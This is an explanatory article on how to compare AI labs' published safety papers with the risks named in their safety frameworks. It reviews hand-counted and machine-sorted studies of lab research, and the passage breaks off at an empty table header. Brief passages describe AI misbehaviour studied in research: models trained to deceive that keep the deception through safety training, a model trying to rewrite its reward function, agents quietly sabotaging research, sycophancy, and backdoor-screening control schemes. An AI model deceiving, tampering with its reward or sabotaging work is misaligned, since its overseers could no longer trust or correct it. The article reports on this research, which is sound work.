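# Comparing AI Labs' Published Safety Research with the Risks They Say Matter Most

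## What does it mean to compare a lab's safety papers with its stated risks?

AI safety research is technical work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act against their developers' intentions. The companies that build the most capable systems do a good deal of this research and publish some of it. They also publish documents naming the dangers they take most seriously. Outside groups have catalogued and graded the research, so a reader can use their catalogues to check whether a company has published work on the dangers it calls grave. The result depends heavily on what counts as a statement of priorities and what counts as research.

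Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, but there is no official list of them. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), who counted safety papers by hand in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, covered only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI because these three had run the largest publicly known training runs and seemed to have the best chatbots. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk, covers those three and six others (Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai). The institute chose companies from a public ranking of models and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia were each represented. California's 2025 transparency law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who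 has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its heavier duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### Where labs state their priorities

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on severe risks. The lab names the risks, sets the capability levels that would trigger concern, and describes the safeguards it will then apply. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the same number and describes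 the documents as outlines of how companies mean to manage catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

OpenAI's framework, for example, ties safeguards to risk thresholds. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" threshold when it can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training make a known threat. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. METR found that the most common dangers across the twelve frameworks were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up their own development by automating AI research.

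In their safety frameworks, labs promise tests and protections, many of which they can deliver without writing a paper. Nearly all the frameworks commit the company to securing its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. That is largely security engineering, and the Future of Life Institute does not grade companies on how much they spend on it because they rarely disclose the amount.

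Research agendas come closer to a plan of study. In an agenda, a lab sets out the problems it intends to work on and the methods it favours. The fullest recent example is Google DeepMind's, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They sort the ways AI could severely harm humanity into four areas:

- misuse, where a user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm;
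- misalignment, where the system knowingly does something its developer did not intend;
- mistakes, where the system causes harm without knowing that it will;
- structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault.

Google DeepMind's agenda lists misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, but covers only the first two. The lab argues that ordinary safety engineering should handle mistakes, and that structural risks often call for new norms or institutions that an AI developer is badly placed to supply. Anyone who cites this list to report that Google DeepMind has neglected structural risks should add that the lab said it was setting them aside, and why.

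Some research agendas are written for people outside the lab. In January 2025, Anthropic published a list of recommended research directions, which its *Alignment Science Blog* describes as problems the company would like to see progress on. An item on such a list may be work that Anthropic hopes someone else will do.

A stated priority is a risk or research aim that a lab names in a framework, an agenda or an official strategy document. Some labs offer none to compare with their papers. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. Labs also change their lists of risks. The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. It would be unfair to judge a lab's 2023 papers against a list of risks it drew up in 2026.

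### What counts as research output

Visible output is the research that an outsider can find. Much of it is papers on arXiv, a public server where scientists post studies without waiting for a journal. Labs also publish research posts on their own websites, from announcements of full papers to preliminary results. With each major model they release a system card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. They also issue technical reports, which are longer studies under the lab's own name. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic released a report on the risk that its deployed models posed from emerging forms of misalignment, and judged that risk very low but not fully negligible.

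Some of the informal material appears nowhere else. Anthropic uses its alignment blog partly for notes that its researchers do not think warrant a full publication. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), its interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, includes minor points that it is unlikely to write a paper about, and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. OpenAI's *Hello World* introduces a similar blog for ideas too early or too narrow for a paper, including work that the company would otherwise not have published. Counting only arXiv papers leaves all of this out, but counting blog posts as well may show OpenAI's output rising once the blog opened, even if its researchers were doing as much as before.

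Counting every post would overstate the amount of research. The list on Anthropic's blog has 19 entries for January to July 2026, but an entry is not always a separate piece of research. Of the April 2025 entries, one presents a paper on whether models report their reasoning faithfully, and another announces the release of that paper's datasets. Two entries from August 2023 are a study and a summary of the same study. The list also includes invitations to apply for a research fellowship.

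Counting only papers, without system cards, is likely to understate labs' work on the dangers that appear most often in their frameworks. Labs test new models for the dangerous abilities described in those frameworks, and they may publish the results only in a system card. California law, as archived by AGORA, also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and a system card satisfies this requirement.

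### The comparison, step by step

Suppose an invented lab, Larkfield, has published a framework and an agenda, and an outsider wants to know whether its research matches them. The outsider begins by listing Larkfield's three stated priorities: misuse of its models to make biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and misalignment.

Next, the outsider collects the lab's output, counting only papers, and finds ten. Three are on mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Two improve methods for training models on people's judgements. One studies a model that researchers trained to deceive so that they could examine the deception. One tests whether AI agents doing research for a lab will quietly do it badly. Two make models harder to "jailbreak", or trick into answering requests they should refuse. The last removes dangerous biology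 from training data.

The third step is to assign each paper to a priority. The six papers on interpretability, training and deception go under misalignment. The paper on research agents goes there too, since an agent that deliberately works badly is misaligned. The jailbreak papers and the biology paper go under biological misuse. In the fourth step, the outsider looks for priorities with few or no papers and finds that the automation of AI research has none.

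Either of two rule changes could raise that count above zero. The outsider could allow the paper on research agents a second label, since it also bears on what happens when AI systems do AI research. The outsider could also count system cards, which the papers-only rule excluded. Larkfield's latest system card has one chapter of tests on biology and another on the model's skill at AI research.

| Larkfield's stated priority | Papers only, one label each | Papers only, second label allowed | Second label allowed, system card included |
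|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Biological misuse | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All labels assigned | 10 | 11 | 13 |

The share of labels assigned to automated AI research rises from zero to 9 per cent and then to 15 per cent across the three columns, although all three cover the same work by Larkfield.

The third step is also difficult because frameworks tend to sort dangers by the harm done, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack, whereas researchers tend to sort their work by method. Delaney and colleagues used categories like "robustness" and "mechanistic interpretability", and none of their eleven categories is a weapon or a type of crime. Someone has to match the papers to the harms, and many papers fit more than one. Larkfield's jailbreak papers would help against a would-be hacker as much as against a would-be poisoner. If the lab had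 also named cyberattacks as a priority, the one-label rule would have left that row at zero even though two of the ten papers reduced the risk.

### Four explanations of an empty cell

A publication gap is a stated priority for which outsiders can see little or no output. The term doesn't imply a particular cause, and there are at least four possible ones.

Larkfield may have done no work on the subject. Critics of the labs tend to have this explanation in mind, and commercial incentives make it plausible in some areas. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour research with quick, certain benefits, and to have less reason to pursue work that would make their products less useful.

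A lab that publishes little about a risk it considers important may have researched that risk privately. Research that makes a system safer sometimes also makes it more capable, and a company may not want competitors to have it. Some results would help attackers bypass safeguards. Writing a paper also takes time that researchers may prefer to spend on other work.

The work may be public under another label, as with the paper on research agents. Delaney and colleagues put each paper only in the category that fit it best, though they acknowledged that some papers fit several. This avoids counting any paper twice, but it undercounts work on subjects that usually come up as secondary themes.

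The outsider's search may also have missed relevant work. Delaney and colleagues read the three companies' websites, then searched arXiv for papers with safety-related terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. If a lab doesn't post a paper on its site, this method misses it when the first author is a university student working with several lab researchers, or when the title lacks those terms. By design, their count also excludes work that a lab shares publicly in some form other than a paper.

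A sceptic can test the last two explanations by rereading the papers with different labels or by searching more widely. Telling the first two apart requires information from inside the company, such as a disclosure, a survey answer or a former employee's account. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges the same problem with its own grades. Because companies control what they disclose, its assessors find it hard to tell a company that shares little from one that does little.

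### Who wants the answer

Funders have the most practical interest in this comparison. Delaney and colleagues wrote for governments and philanthropists who pay for safety research and might waste money duplicating work the companies will do anyway. They advise funders to back different approaches from the companies', so that one failure does not undermine the whole effort. They add that a map of company research is not enough to choose grants, because funders must also consider how promising an approach is, whether it could do harm and who is best placed to pursue it. Labs also fund outside research, and a count of their own papers would miss that money. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, which supports independent work on the risks of misaligned AI, and said it wanted to back ideas that people can pursue outside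 frontier labs.

A researcher choosing a field faces a similar question. A topic with no published lab papers may be one where a single person could make a difference, or labs may already have results on it that they will not share. Delaney and colleagues suggest that academics are well suited to interpretability, which does not require the largest models and lends itself to publication.

The California law in AGORA's archive requires large developers to publish, and comply with, a framework of protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The law does not require anyone to publish research papers, so a gap between a lab's papers and its stated risks could prompt an official to ask questions but would not be a violation.

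Some people, including journalists, customers, employees and voters, just want to know whether the labs keep their word. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to safety practice. It pointed to Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, whose leaders' reassuring public messages diverge from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Its reviewers used an index of 37 indicators, only one of which is published technical safety research. Anthropic ranked first, partly because of its research, with an overall grade of C+.

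## What did the 2024 hand count of lab safety papers find?

In a September 2024 study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on safe AI development published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Four research areas account for 69 of the papers, five account for the other 11, and two have none. The count is now more than two years old and doesn't cover later work. Other researchers have since built on the study's list of papers, and the figures depend heavily on the rules used to compile it.

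### How the researchers built the list

Delaney and colleagues settled on their categories before they counted any papers. They defined safe AI development as developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accident. This is broader than "alignment", which usually means making a system act as its developer intends. They reviewed research agendas and surveys of the field, seven of which they name as their main sources, and consulted experts. They then grouped the approaches they found into 11 categories. Because the categories came from the whole field, they could include approaches on which the companies had published nothing, which a list drawn from the companies' own papers would have missed. However, none of the seven main sources was a lab's safety framework, so the categories reflect researchers' ideas about how to make AI safe rather than the dangers the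 labs had named.

The count covered papers relevant to safe AI development from the three companies during the 31 months under study. Delaney and colleagues attributed a paper to a company if it appeared on the company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. For Google, they counted DeepMind's papers, but not Google Brain's, until the two groups merged into Google DeepMind in April 2023, and the merged group's papers after that. They left out Meta, Microsoft and the rest of Google, but acknowledged that these companies would be relevant on some of their criteria.

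The researchers searched the three companies' websites by hand. They searched arXiv with a program they wrote, then reviewed its results by hand. A paper that appeared only on arXiv needed a first author at one of the companies and a safety-related term in its title. Papers on a company's website did not have to meet either condition.

The researchers usually judged relevance from the title and abstract, and turned to the rest of the paper when unsure. They gave each paper the one category that fitted it best, then checked their choices with a language model and changed some of them as a result. Stein-Perlman (2024) shared the study that October in *IAPS*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that the project's online files wrongly labelled two papers as interpretability. Delaney explained that those labels came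 from OpenAI's GPT-4o model and were not final. The researchers had reviewed them and moved both papers. They moved one, on how to tell whether a system counts as an agent, to safety by design, and the other, on "prover-verifier games", in which a model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check, to human feedback.

Another commenter asked for a flow chart, as reviews of scientific literature often include, showing how many papers the researchers found and discarded at each step. The study's description of its method gives only the final count of 80. Readers therefore can't tell whether the researchers rejected ten papers as irrelevant or several hundred, or how much the total depends on what they considered relevant.

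### What the 80 papers were about

| Research area | What the work aims to do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's preferences, even when people struggle to judge the output | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's weights into concepts that people can understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Improve a system's worst performance on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
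| Safety evaluations | Find out whether a system has dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Find out whether systems try to gain power, and curb the tendency | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Make systems report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Build new kinds of AI that are safe from the outset, for example with formal proofs | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Make a model deliberately worse at chosen dangerous tasks | 2 | 3% |
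| Model organisms of misalignment | Build simple models that show a worrying trait, and try out safety techniques on them | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Understand and reduce risks from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Make a model less dangerous even if it is misaligned | 0 | 0% |

Because of rounding, the shares add up to 102 per cent.

The largest area centres on reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a model's outputs, and training then adjusts the model's weights to make outputs the raters would call helpful more likely. The method gets harder to use as models improve, since people can't reliably grade answers they don't fully understand. Collecting enough human judgements may also become too slow and expensive. Researchers call the difficulty of judging such answers the scalable oversight problem, and Delaney and colleagues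 put the proposed remedies in the same category. In some, a second model does the grading. In Constitutional AI, for instance, a model judges outputs against written principles. In debate, two copies of a model argue and criticise each other's reasoning before a human judge. Iterated distillation and amplification starts with a person helped by many copies of a trusted model. Researchers train a stronger model to imitate that team, then repeat the process.

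It is debatable whether all 31 of these papers count as safety research. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers first developed human feedback as a safety technique, but that it also makes chatbots more useful, and that no clear line separates safety research from capabilities research. Conmy objected that their category took in almost any paper on post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training, if it mentioned "aligning" something. Delaney did not address this in his reply. If Conmy is right, the 39 per cent partly reflects how broadly Delaney and colleagues defined the category, and a stricter reader would consider some of the 31 papers ordinary product development.

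Interpretability is easier to define. Delaney and colleagues give the example of a 2024 Anthropic study in which Templeton and colleagues found "features" in a medium-sized language model. Features are internal patterns that correspond to concepts, including unsafe code, deception and power-seeking. Templeton and colleagues changed how the model behaved by turning some of these features up or down. They presented this as evidence that the approach might help with safety, but acknowledged serious limitations.

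Robustness research studies how models handle inputs that differ from their training data, whether by accident or because someone designed them to cause errors. A self-driving car that has learned to stop at red octagons may drive past a stop sign of another shape. In adversarial training, developers generate inputs that make a model fail and then train it on them. The same work can make it harder for a user to coax bioweapon advice out of a chatbot.

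The nine papers on safety evaluations belong to a field with two branches. Tests for dangerous capabilities check whether a model could, for example, design a cyberweapon or copy its own weights to a new server. Alignment evaluations check whether a model tends to use its abilities for harm, perhaps because it is pursuing goals its users never intended.

The remaining areas are much smaller, and they overlap. Research on honesty includes attempts to detect lies and to draw out knowledge that a model has but doesn't report. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability could help with both, but they kept it separate because people usually discuss it as its own field. Under power-seeking, they cite an experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function, the program that scores its behaviour during training. They note that this also overlaps with model organisms.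 The model-organisms row has one paper, so moving one there from the power-seeking row would double its count.

The safety by design category covered three very different programmes. One aims to prove mathematically that an AI system falls below a set level of risk. Another aims to define ideas such as "agency" and "optimisation" rigorously enough to design safe systems from first principles. The third aims to model AI closely on the human brain, in the hope that it would then share more human values. All three programmes would mean moving away from deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems. The three companies had published two papers in this category.

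Unlearning removes specific knowledge from a model. In one experiment the study describes, researchers found the weights where a model represented certain dangerous concepts and disturbed them. The model's score on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity fell almost to the level of guessing, while its general ability hardly changed.

A model organism in biology is a species, such as the mouse, that scientists study because experiments on humans would be too difficult or risky. Researchers build misaligned models for the same reason. In the study's main example, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to be deceptive and found that the deception generally survived standard safety training.

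### Which company wrote what

Delaney and colleagues chart how each category divides among the three companies, but in their text they give the split only for interpretability. Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 interpretability papers, about 70 per cent. They suggest that the company's history and values might explain this better than commercial incentives that apply to every lab.

The study's statement that Anthropic wrote "12 out of 17" interpretability papers is out of date. It comes from the first version, and the researchers did not update it when they corrected the study, whose table now lists 19 interpretability papers. If the correction only added papers to the category, Anthropic wrote 12 to 14 of the 19, or 63 to 74 per cent, which is still most of them.

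The researchers also mention some differences between companies in the text. Both of the recent unlearning papers they name came from DeepMind. They credit Anthropic's researchers with pioneering model organisms, and thought Anthropic might continue that work even if other companies saw little reason to. In the smallest categories, an apparent difference between companies may therefore reflect the work of one team.

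### The first version and its correction

The figures above come from the second version of the study, which the researchers finished on 25 September 2024. The first version covered 61 papers in eight categories, but a fault in the program that searched arXiv had excluded relevant papers. Delaney and colleagues apologised on the institute's website and left the original version on arXiv as a record.

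| Research area | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 21 (34%) | 31 (39%) |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 17 (28%) | 19 (24%) |
| Robustness | 8 (13%) | 10 (13%) |
| Safety evaluations | 7 (11%) | 9 (11%) |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 (5%) | 3 (4%) |
| Honest AI | 2 (3%) | 3 (4%) |
| Safety by design | 2 (3%) | 2 (3%) |
| Unlearning | 0 | 2 (3%) |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 (2%) | 1 (1%) |
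| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0 |
| All papers | 61 | 80 |

The correction added 19 papers, almost a third of the original total, and ten of them were about human feedback. The gap between the two largest areas, human feedback and interpretability, widened from four papers to twelve, so the companies' work on them no longer looked nearly equal. The order of the four largest areas stayed the same.

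The correction changed the conclusion about unlearning more than about any other area. Because of the faulty program, the first version counted no company papers on unlearning and listed it among the approaches that only people outside the companies had explored. In the corrected version, Delaney and colleagues write that DeepMind had recently published several papers on it, and they expect companies to do somewhat more. A funder who relied on the first version might have paid for unlearning research believing that no leading lab had worked on it.

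The researchers' main conclusion was that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design would progress slowly without outside funding. The correction did not change the number of papers in any of these areas, so it did not affect the evidence for that conclusion. They also considered whether work in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

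### How the rules produced zeros

Even a program that works perfectly can leave a category empty if the rules exclude the relevant papers. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that this happened with multi-agent safety, which studies what goes wrong when AI systems interact. For example, self-driving cars might fail to cooperate and collide, or pricing programs might collude against customers. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacting to one another helped wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market temporarily.

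DeepMind had already done relevant research, including Melting Pot, a set of tests for how AI agents cooperate and compete in groups. Its staff had also contributed to papers on norms and cooperation among agents. The count included none of this work. Some papers had a first author who worked elsewhere, and DeepMind's website did not link to others. Some titles lacked the terms that the program searched for, and the researchers give "Melting Pot 2.0" as an example.

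The definition of safety research may also have affected the count. Delaney and colleagues say they found no papers within their scope specifically on making groups of AI systems safe, although they knew of papers on multi-agent interaction in general. Counting any study of cooperation between agents as safety research would put DeepMind's total above zero, while a stricter definition might leave it at zero even if every paper were found. As further evidence of the companies' interest, they note that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Allan Dafoe sat on the board of a charity that funds research on cooperation and AI. They conclude that their zero understates the companies' work in this area.

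The zero for controlling untrusted AIs has a different cause. Control researchers assume that a model might be working against its developers, and look for ways to use it safely anyway. In one scheme, a weaker model that the developers trust screens code written by a stronger model and flags possible "backdoors", or hidden ways in, for people to check. When Delaney and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one paper explicitly framed in these terms, which Greenblatt and colleagues had posted in December 2023, about seven months before the period under study ended. Much of the technique was older. Greenblatt and colleagues compared the screening scheme to earlier work in which models help people evaluate other models, and such research would have been counted under human feedback. A company could therefore have published a similar method in 2022 without adding to the control row. The zero is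 good evidence that the three companies had not taken up the term "control" by July 2024, but weaker evidence that they had done no work that would help with controlling untrusted AIs.

The count also missed papers on interpretability, the second-largest area. In his LessWrong comments, Conmy estimated that it left out about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work from the period. When Delaney asked for examples, Conmy listed three papers that he considered plainly about interpretability, and two more that would qualify under a definition as loose as the one the researchers used for human feedback. He also listed two posts by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which he considered comparable to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes that Delaney and colleagues had counted as a paper.

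Delaney replied that neither of their search methods had found most of the papers on Conmy's list, and agreed that this was a limitation. He declined to add them because doing so at one person's suggestion would be ad hoc and would treat the companies inconsistently, since Conmy knew Google DeepMind's output well and nobody had sent a similar list for OpenAI. Delaney said they had included *Circuits Updates* because Anthropic called it a paper on its website, and they used each company's own label rather than judge for themselves what counted as a paper.

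Both decisions are reasonable, but together they make comparison between companies unreliable. Anthropic labels even informal notes as papers, so the count includes them but leaves out similar work that Google DeepMind publishes as blog posts. Adding all seven of Conmy's items would raise interpretability from 19 of 80 papers to 26 of 87, or from 24 to 30 per cent. Anthropic's share of the category would fall to about half. Conmy said his list was incomplete because he left out some related work whose authors mostly listed Google Research as their affiliation, believing that the study's rules excluded it.

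### What lay outside the count

Delaney and colleagues said they had deliberately excluded several kinds of research. One was work on reducing the risks of AI systems already released, such as ways to correct a model in use. Another was technical research that supports governance, such as methods of protecting powerful models from theft. They also excluded attempts to make the world more resilient to AI, such as using AI to strengthen defences against cyberattacks.

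These limits suited a study of how to develop safe AI, but they make the count hard to compare with the labs' safety frameworks. Nearly all the frameworks commit companies to protecting their model weights, and they commonly name cyberattacks as a danger. The study did not count research on securing weights or on using AI to defend against cyberattacks.

The study did not sort the papers it counted by the danger they address. Research that might help prevent a biological attack could be in the robustness row if it stops users from extracting instructions, the evaluations row if it measures what a model knows, or the unlearning row if it removes that knowledge. These three rows hold 21 papers in total, but the table does not show how many concern biology. It also has no row for the automation of AI research, which several labs' frameworks treat as a risk in itself.

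Stein-Perlman later compiled his own *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, which grew partly out of the study's spreadsheet and which he considered an improvement. He was more selective about what counted as safety research, focusing on work relevant to extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and he included useful research that companies had not published as papers. He dropped a plan to have safety researchers score each item for quality, mainly because he expected to struggle to find scorers. He warned that the list was unreliable and that he had been inconsistent about what to include. He also mostly ignored collaborations between labs and outside researchers, an omission he called "pretty bad". The first-author rule had excluded much the same kind of work from the earlier count.

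In *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025) used the original list by Delaney and colleagues as their source for papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They combined those papers with records from OpenAlex, a public database of research, to study 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities.

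## What do larger machine-sorted counts show?

Delaney and colleagues judged every paper themselves and covered three companies over 31 months. Strauss and colleagues used language models for most of the sorting, which let them cover five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They work on the Social Science Research Council's AI Disclosures Project, which studies the possible harms of unrestrained commercialisation of AI. That is why they also looked for research on AI products already in use, which the 2024 study deliberately left out.

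Strauss and colleagues identified 383 company papers and 795 university papers on safety and reliability. Only about 4 per cent of the companies' papers on generative AI touched on high-risk uses, such as medicine, or on problems such as misinformation and persuasion. The team released the study as a working paper in April 2025. The peer-reviewed version, published in the journal *IEEE Access* in 2026, has the same totals, so its data still end in March 2025.

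### How Strauss and colleagues gathered and sorted the papers

Most of the records came from OpenAlex, which the researchers searched for work with an author at one of the eleven institutions and one of these terms in its title or abstract: "language model", "LLM", "GPT", "BERT" (an early Google language model), "transformer" (the design behind most language models), "generative model" or "foundation model". They removed editorials, letters and retractions, and usually kept the journal version of a paper that also existed as a preprint.

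OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic, and it omits papers that companies post only on their own websites. To fill this gap, Strauss and colleagues collected research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's sites and added Delaney and colleagues' list for those two companies. They left out system cards, product promotions and posts that only repeated a paper. They did not use the earlier list of Google DeepMind's papers or collect papers from Meta's website, so they warn that they probably understate the companies' influence.

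These choices treat the companies unequally. Strauss and colleagues counted all research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites as generative AI, whatever its wording, but counted a Google DeepMind paper only if it contained one of the search terms. They might therefore have missed a Google DeepMind study of cooperation among game-playing agents that they would have counted if OpenAI had posted it. The filter could also let in papers unrelated to AI, such as electrical engineering papers about transformers.

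The researchers then picked out the safety papers in two steps. They searched titles and abstracts for 23 terms, from "alignment" and "oversight" to much more general words such as "control", "evaluation" and "testing". Roughly half the papers contained at least one. A language model then reviewed those papers and rejected around two-thirds of them, leaving 1,178. Finally, a model put each remaining paper into one of eight categories and wrote a justification for its choice:

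- testing and evaluation, which includes ordinary performance benchmarks as well as tests for risks and flaws;
- alignment, which includes deception, power-seeking and reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing what the developer wanted);
- interpretability and transparency;
- privacy and security, from hostile inputs to the theft of model weights;
- ethics and bias, which concerns unjustified differences in how models treat groups of people;
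- policy and governance;
- multi-agent and agentic safety, on systems that act with some independence or interact with each other;
- post-deployment risks and model traits, which covers the effects of products on sale, including addictiveness, persuasion and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them).

This definition of safety is much broader than the one used for the hand count, which did not cover weight security, governance or bias. The 383 company papers also come from more companies and a period twice as long, so the difference between 80 and 383 is not evidence of growth.

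It is also unclear which model did the sorting. Strauss and colleagues name OpenAI's o3-mini in their main text, GPT-4o mini in their chart notes, and both o3-mini and o4-mini in their appendix. They report no comparison of the model's labels with human labels, but they published their code and data, so others can make one.

### Fractional authorship

Computer science papers often have dozens of authors from several institutions, so researchers who count papers by institution have to decide how to divide the credit. Under fractional authorship, an institution with *a* of a paper's *n* authors receives credit for *a/n* of the paper and *a/n* of its citations.

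Suppose ten people write a paper, and other researchers cite it 200 times. Five of the ten work at Google DeepMind, two at Stanford and three at a university outside the study. Google DeepMind gets 0.5 of a paper and 100 citations, and Stanford gets 0.2 of a paper and 40 citations. The totals leave out the other 0.3 of a paper and 60 citations. If this paper appeared only on arXiv, the rule that Delaney and colleagues used would give Google DeepMind a whole paper or none, depending on which author was listed first.

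The method weights every author equally, so a person who ran one test counts as much as the project's leader. It also assigns each author to one institution. When an author lists several, Strauss and colleagues choose one of the eleven they track. If one of the three outside authors in the example had also listed Google DeepMind, perhaps after a summer there, the company's share would be 0.6 instead of 0.5.

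Counting by fractional authorship reduces the companies' safety papers from 383 to 255 and the universities' from 795 to 438. The universities lose more because a larger share of their papers' co-authors work elsewhere. This method also partly corrects the hand count's omission of collaborations. A paper led by a student with several lab researchers as co-authors now adds to the lab's total, although in proportion to the number of lab researchers named, not the work they did.

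### What share of company research is about safety?

The working paper contains an ambiguity that changes this share. Its data table lists 383 safety papers for companies and 795 for universities. Under "All Generative AI", it lists 2,157 and 6,104, which add up to 8,261. That is 1,178 fewer than the headline total of 9,439, and 1,178 is also the total number of safety papers.

| | Companies | Universities |
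|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 383 | 795 |
| Papers listed as "All Generative AI" | 2,157 | 6,104 |
| Safety share if "all" leaves out the safety papers | 15% | 12% |
| Safety share if "all" includes the safety papers | 18% | 13% |

The headline total makes sense only if "all" means all the other papers, in which case safety accounts for 15 per cent of company papers. The figures adjusted for authorship support this reading. The companies' 255 safety papers and 1,272 papers listed as "all" add up to 1,527, the total the researchers give elsewhere for the companies' generative AI research. The researchers also put the adjusted safety shares at 16 per cent for companies and 12 per cent for universities. If "all" included the safety papers, the shares would be 20 and 14 per cent.

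Companies published a somewhat larger share of safety papers than universities did, under a definition that counts a good deal of ordinary testing as safety research. Most of the companies' safety work was on testing and evaluation or alignment, and both grew quickly after 2022. Policy, governance and post-deployment risks received little attention throughout. Strauss and colleagues also found very little research on agents, even though companies had begun to sell them.

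The post-deployment category is small partly because each paper could have only one label, and the model put several papers on sycophancy and persuasion under alignment or elsewhere. The researchers noticed this and counted papers on those subjects again by keyword.

They make a stronger claim about ethics and bias in their summary of findings than in the body of the paper. In the summary, they write that only academics now pay attention to the subject. In the body, they write that it is far more prominent in the citations of academic work than in those of company work, a claim the data support better. They see the companies' emphasis on alignment and testing as broadly in line with the findings of Delaney and colleagues and of an earlier machine-assisted study, in which Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University examined clusters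 of research in three areas of AI safety in 2022.

### Whose papers get cited

| Authorship-adjusted figures for all generative AI research | Citations per paper | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |
| Five companies | 78 | 1,527 | 119,845 |
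| Six universities | 22 | 3,578 | 78,858 |

The universities wrote more than twice as many papers as the companies but received about a third fewer citations. Google DeepMind alone received more citations than the four most-cited universities combined. Citations of safety papers are similarly concentrated. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more than any of the six universities, though only Google DeepMind has more safety papers than every university. Strauss and colleagues also tested whether the companies' advantage came from their choice of topics. After allowing for topic, they estimated that a company paper had up to about a 9 per cent chance of being among the most-cited 1 per cent, compared with at most 1 or 2 per cent for a university paper.

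Omitting a single paper can change a citation total substantially, because a few papers attract so many citations. Strauss and colleagues note in a footnote that their data seem to lack OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback. That paper has around 13,000 citations, and all its authors worked at OpenAI. The data contain only an earlier version, posted on OpenAI's website, with no citations recorded. Adding the 13,000 would raise OpenAI's total from 17,709 to about 30,700.

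The omission strengthens the researchers' argument, because it means the companies have more influence than the researchers reported. It also shows that the totals are a poor measure of how much safety research a lab does. One paper from 2022 could account for more than 40 per cent of OpenAI's corrected total, and critics of the 2024 hand count disputed whether its method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, belongs in the safety category.

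Some of the difference in citations per paper between Anthropic and the universities probably comes from how the papers were collected. Anthropic's papers came from its website and the earlier hand-made list, and companies tend to feature work they expect people to notice. The universities' papers came from a database that also records minor work.

### Few papers on high-risk uses

Strauss and colleagues separately searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for keywords, whether or not the model had labelled the papers as safety research. They chose eight topics, partly based on lawsuits against AI companies. The counts in the table below are theirs, adjusted for authorship, and the rates are those counts divided by 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

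| Topic | Some of the search words | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
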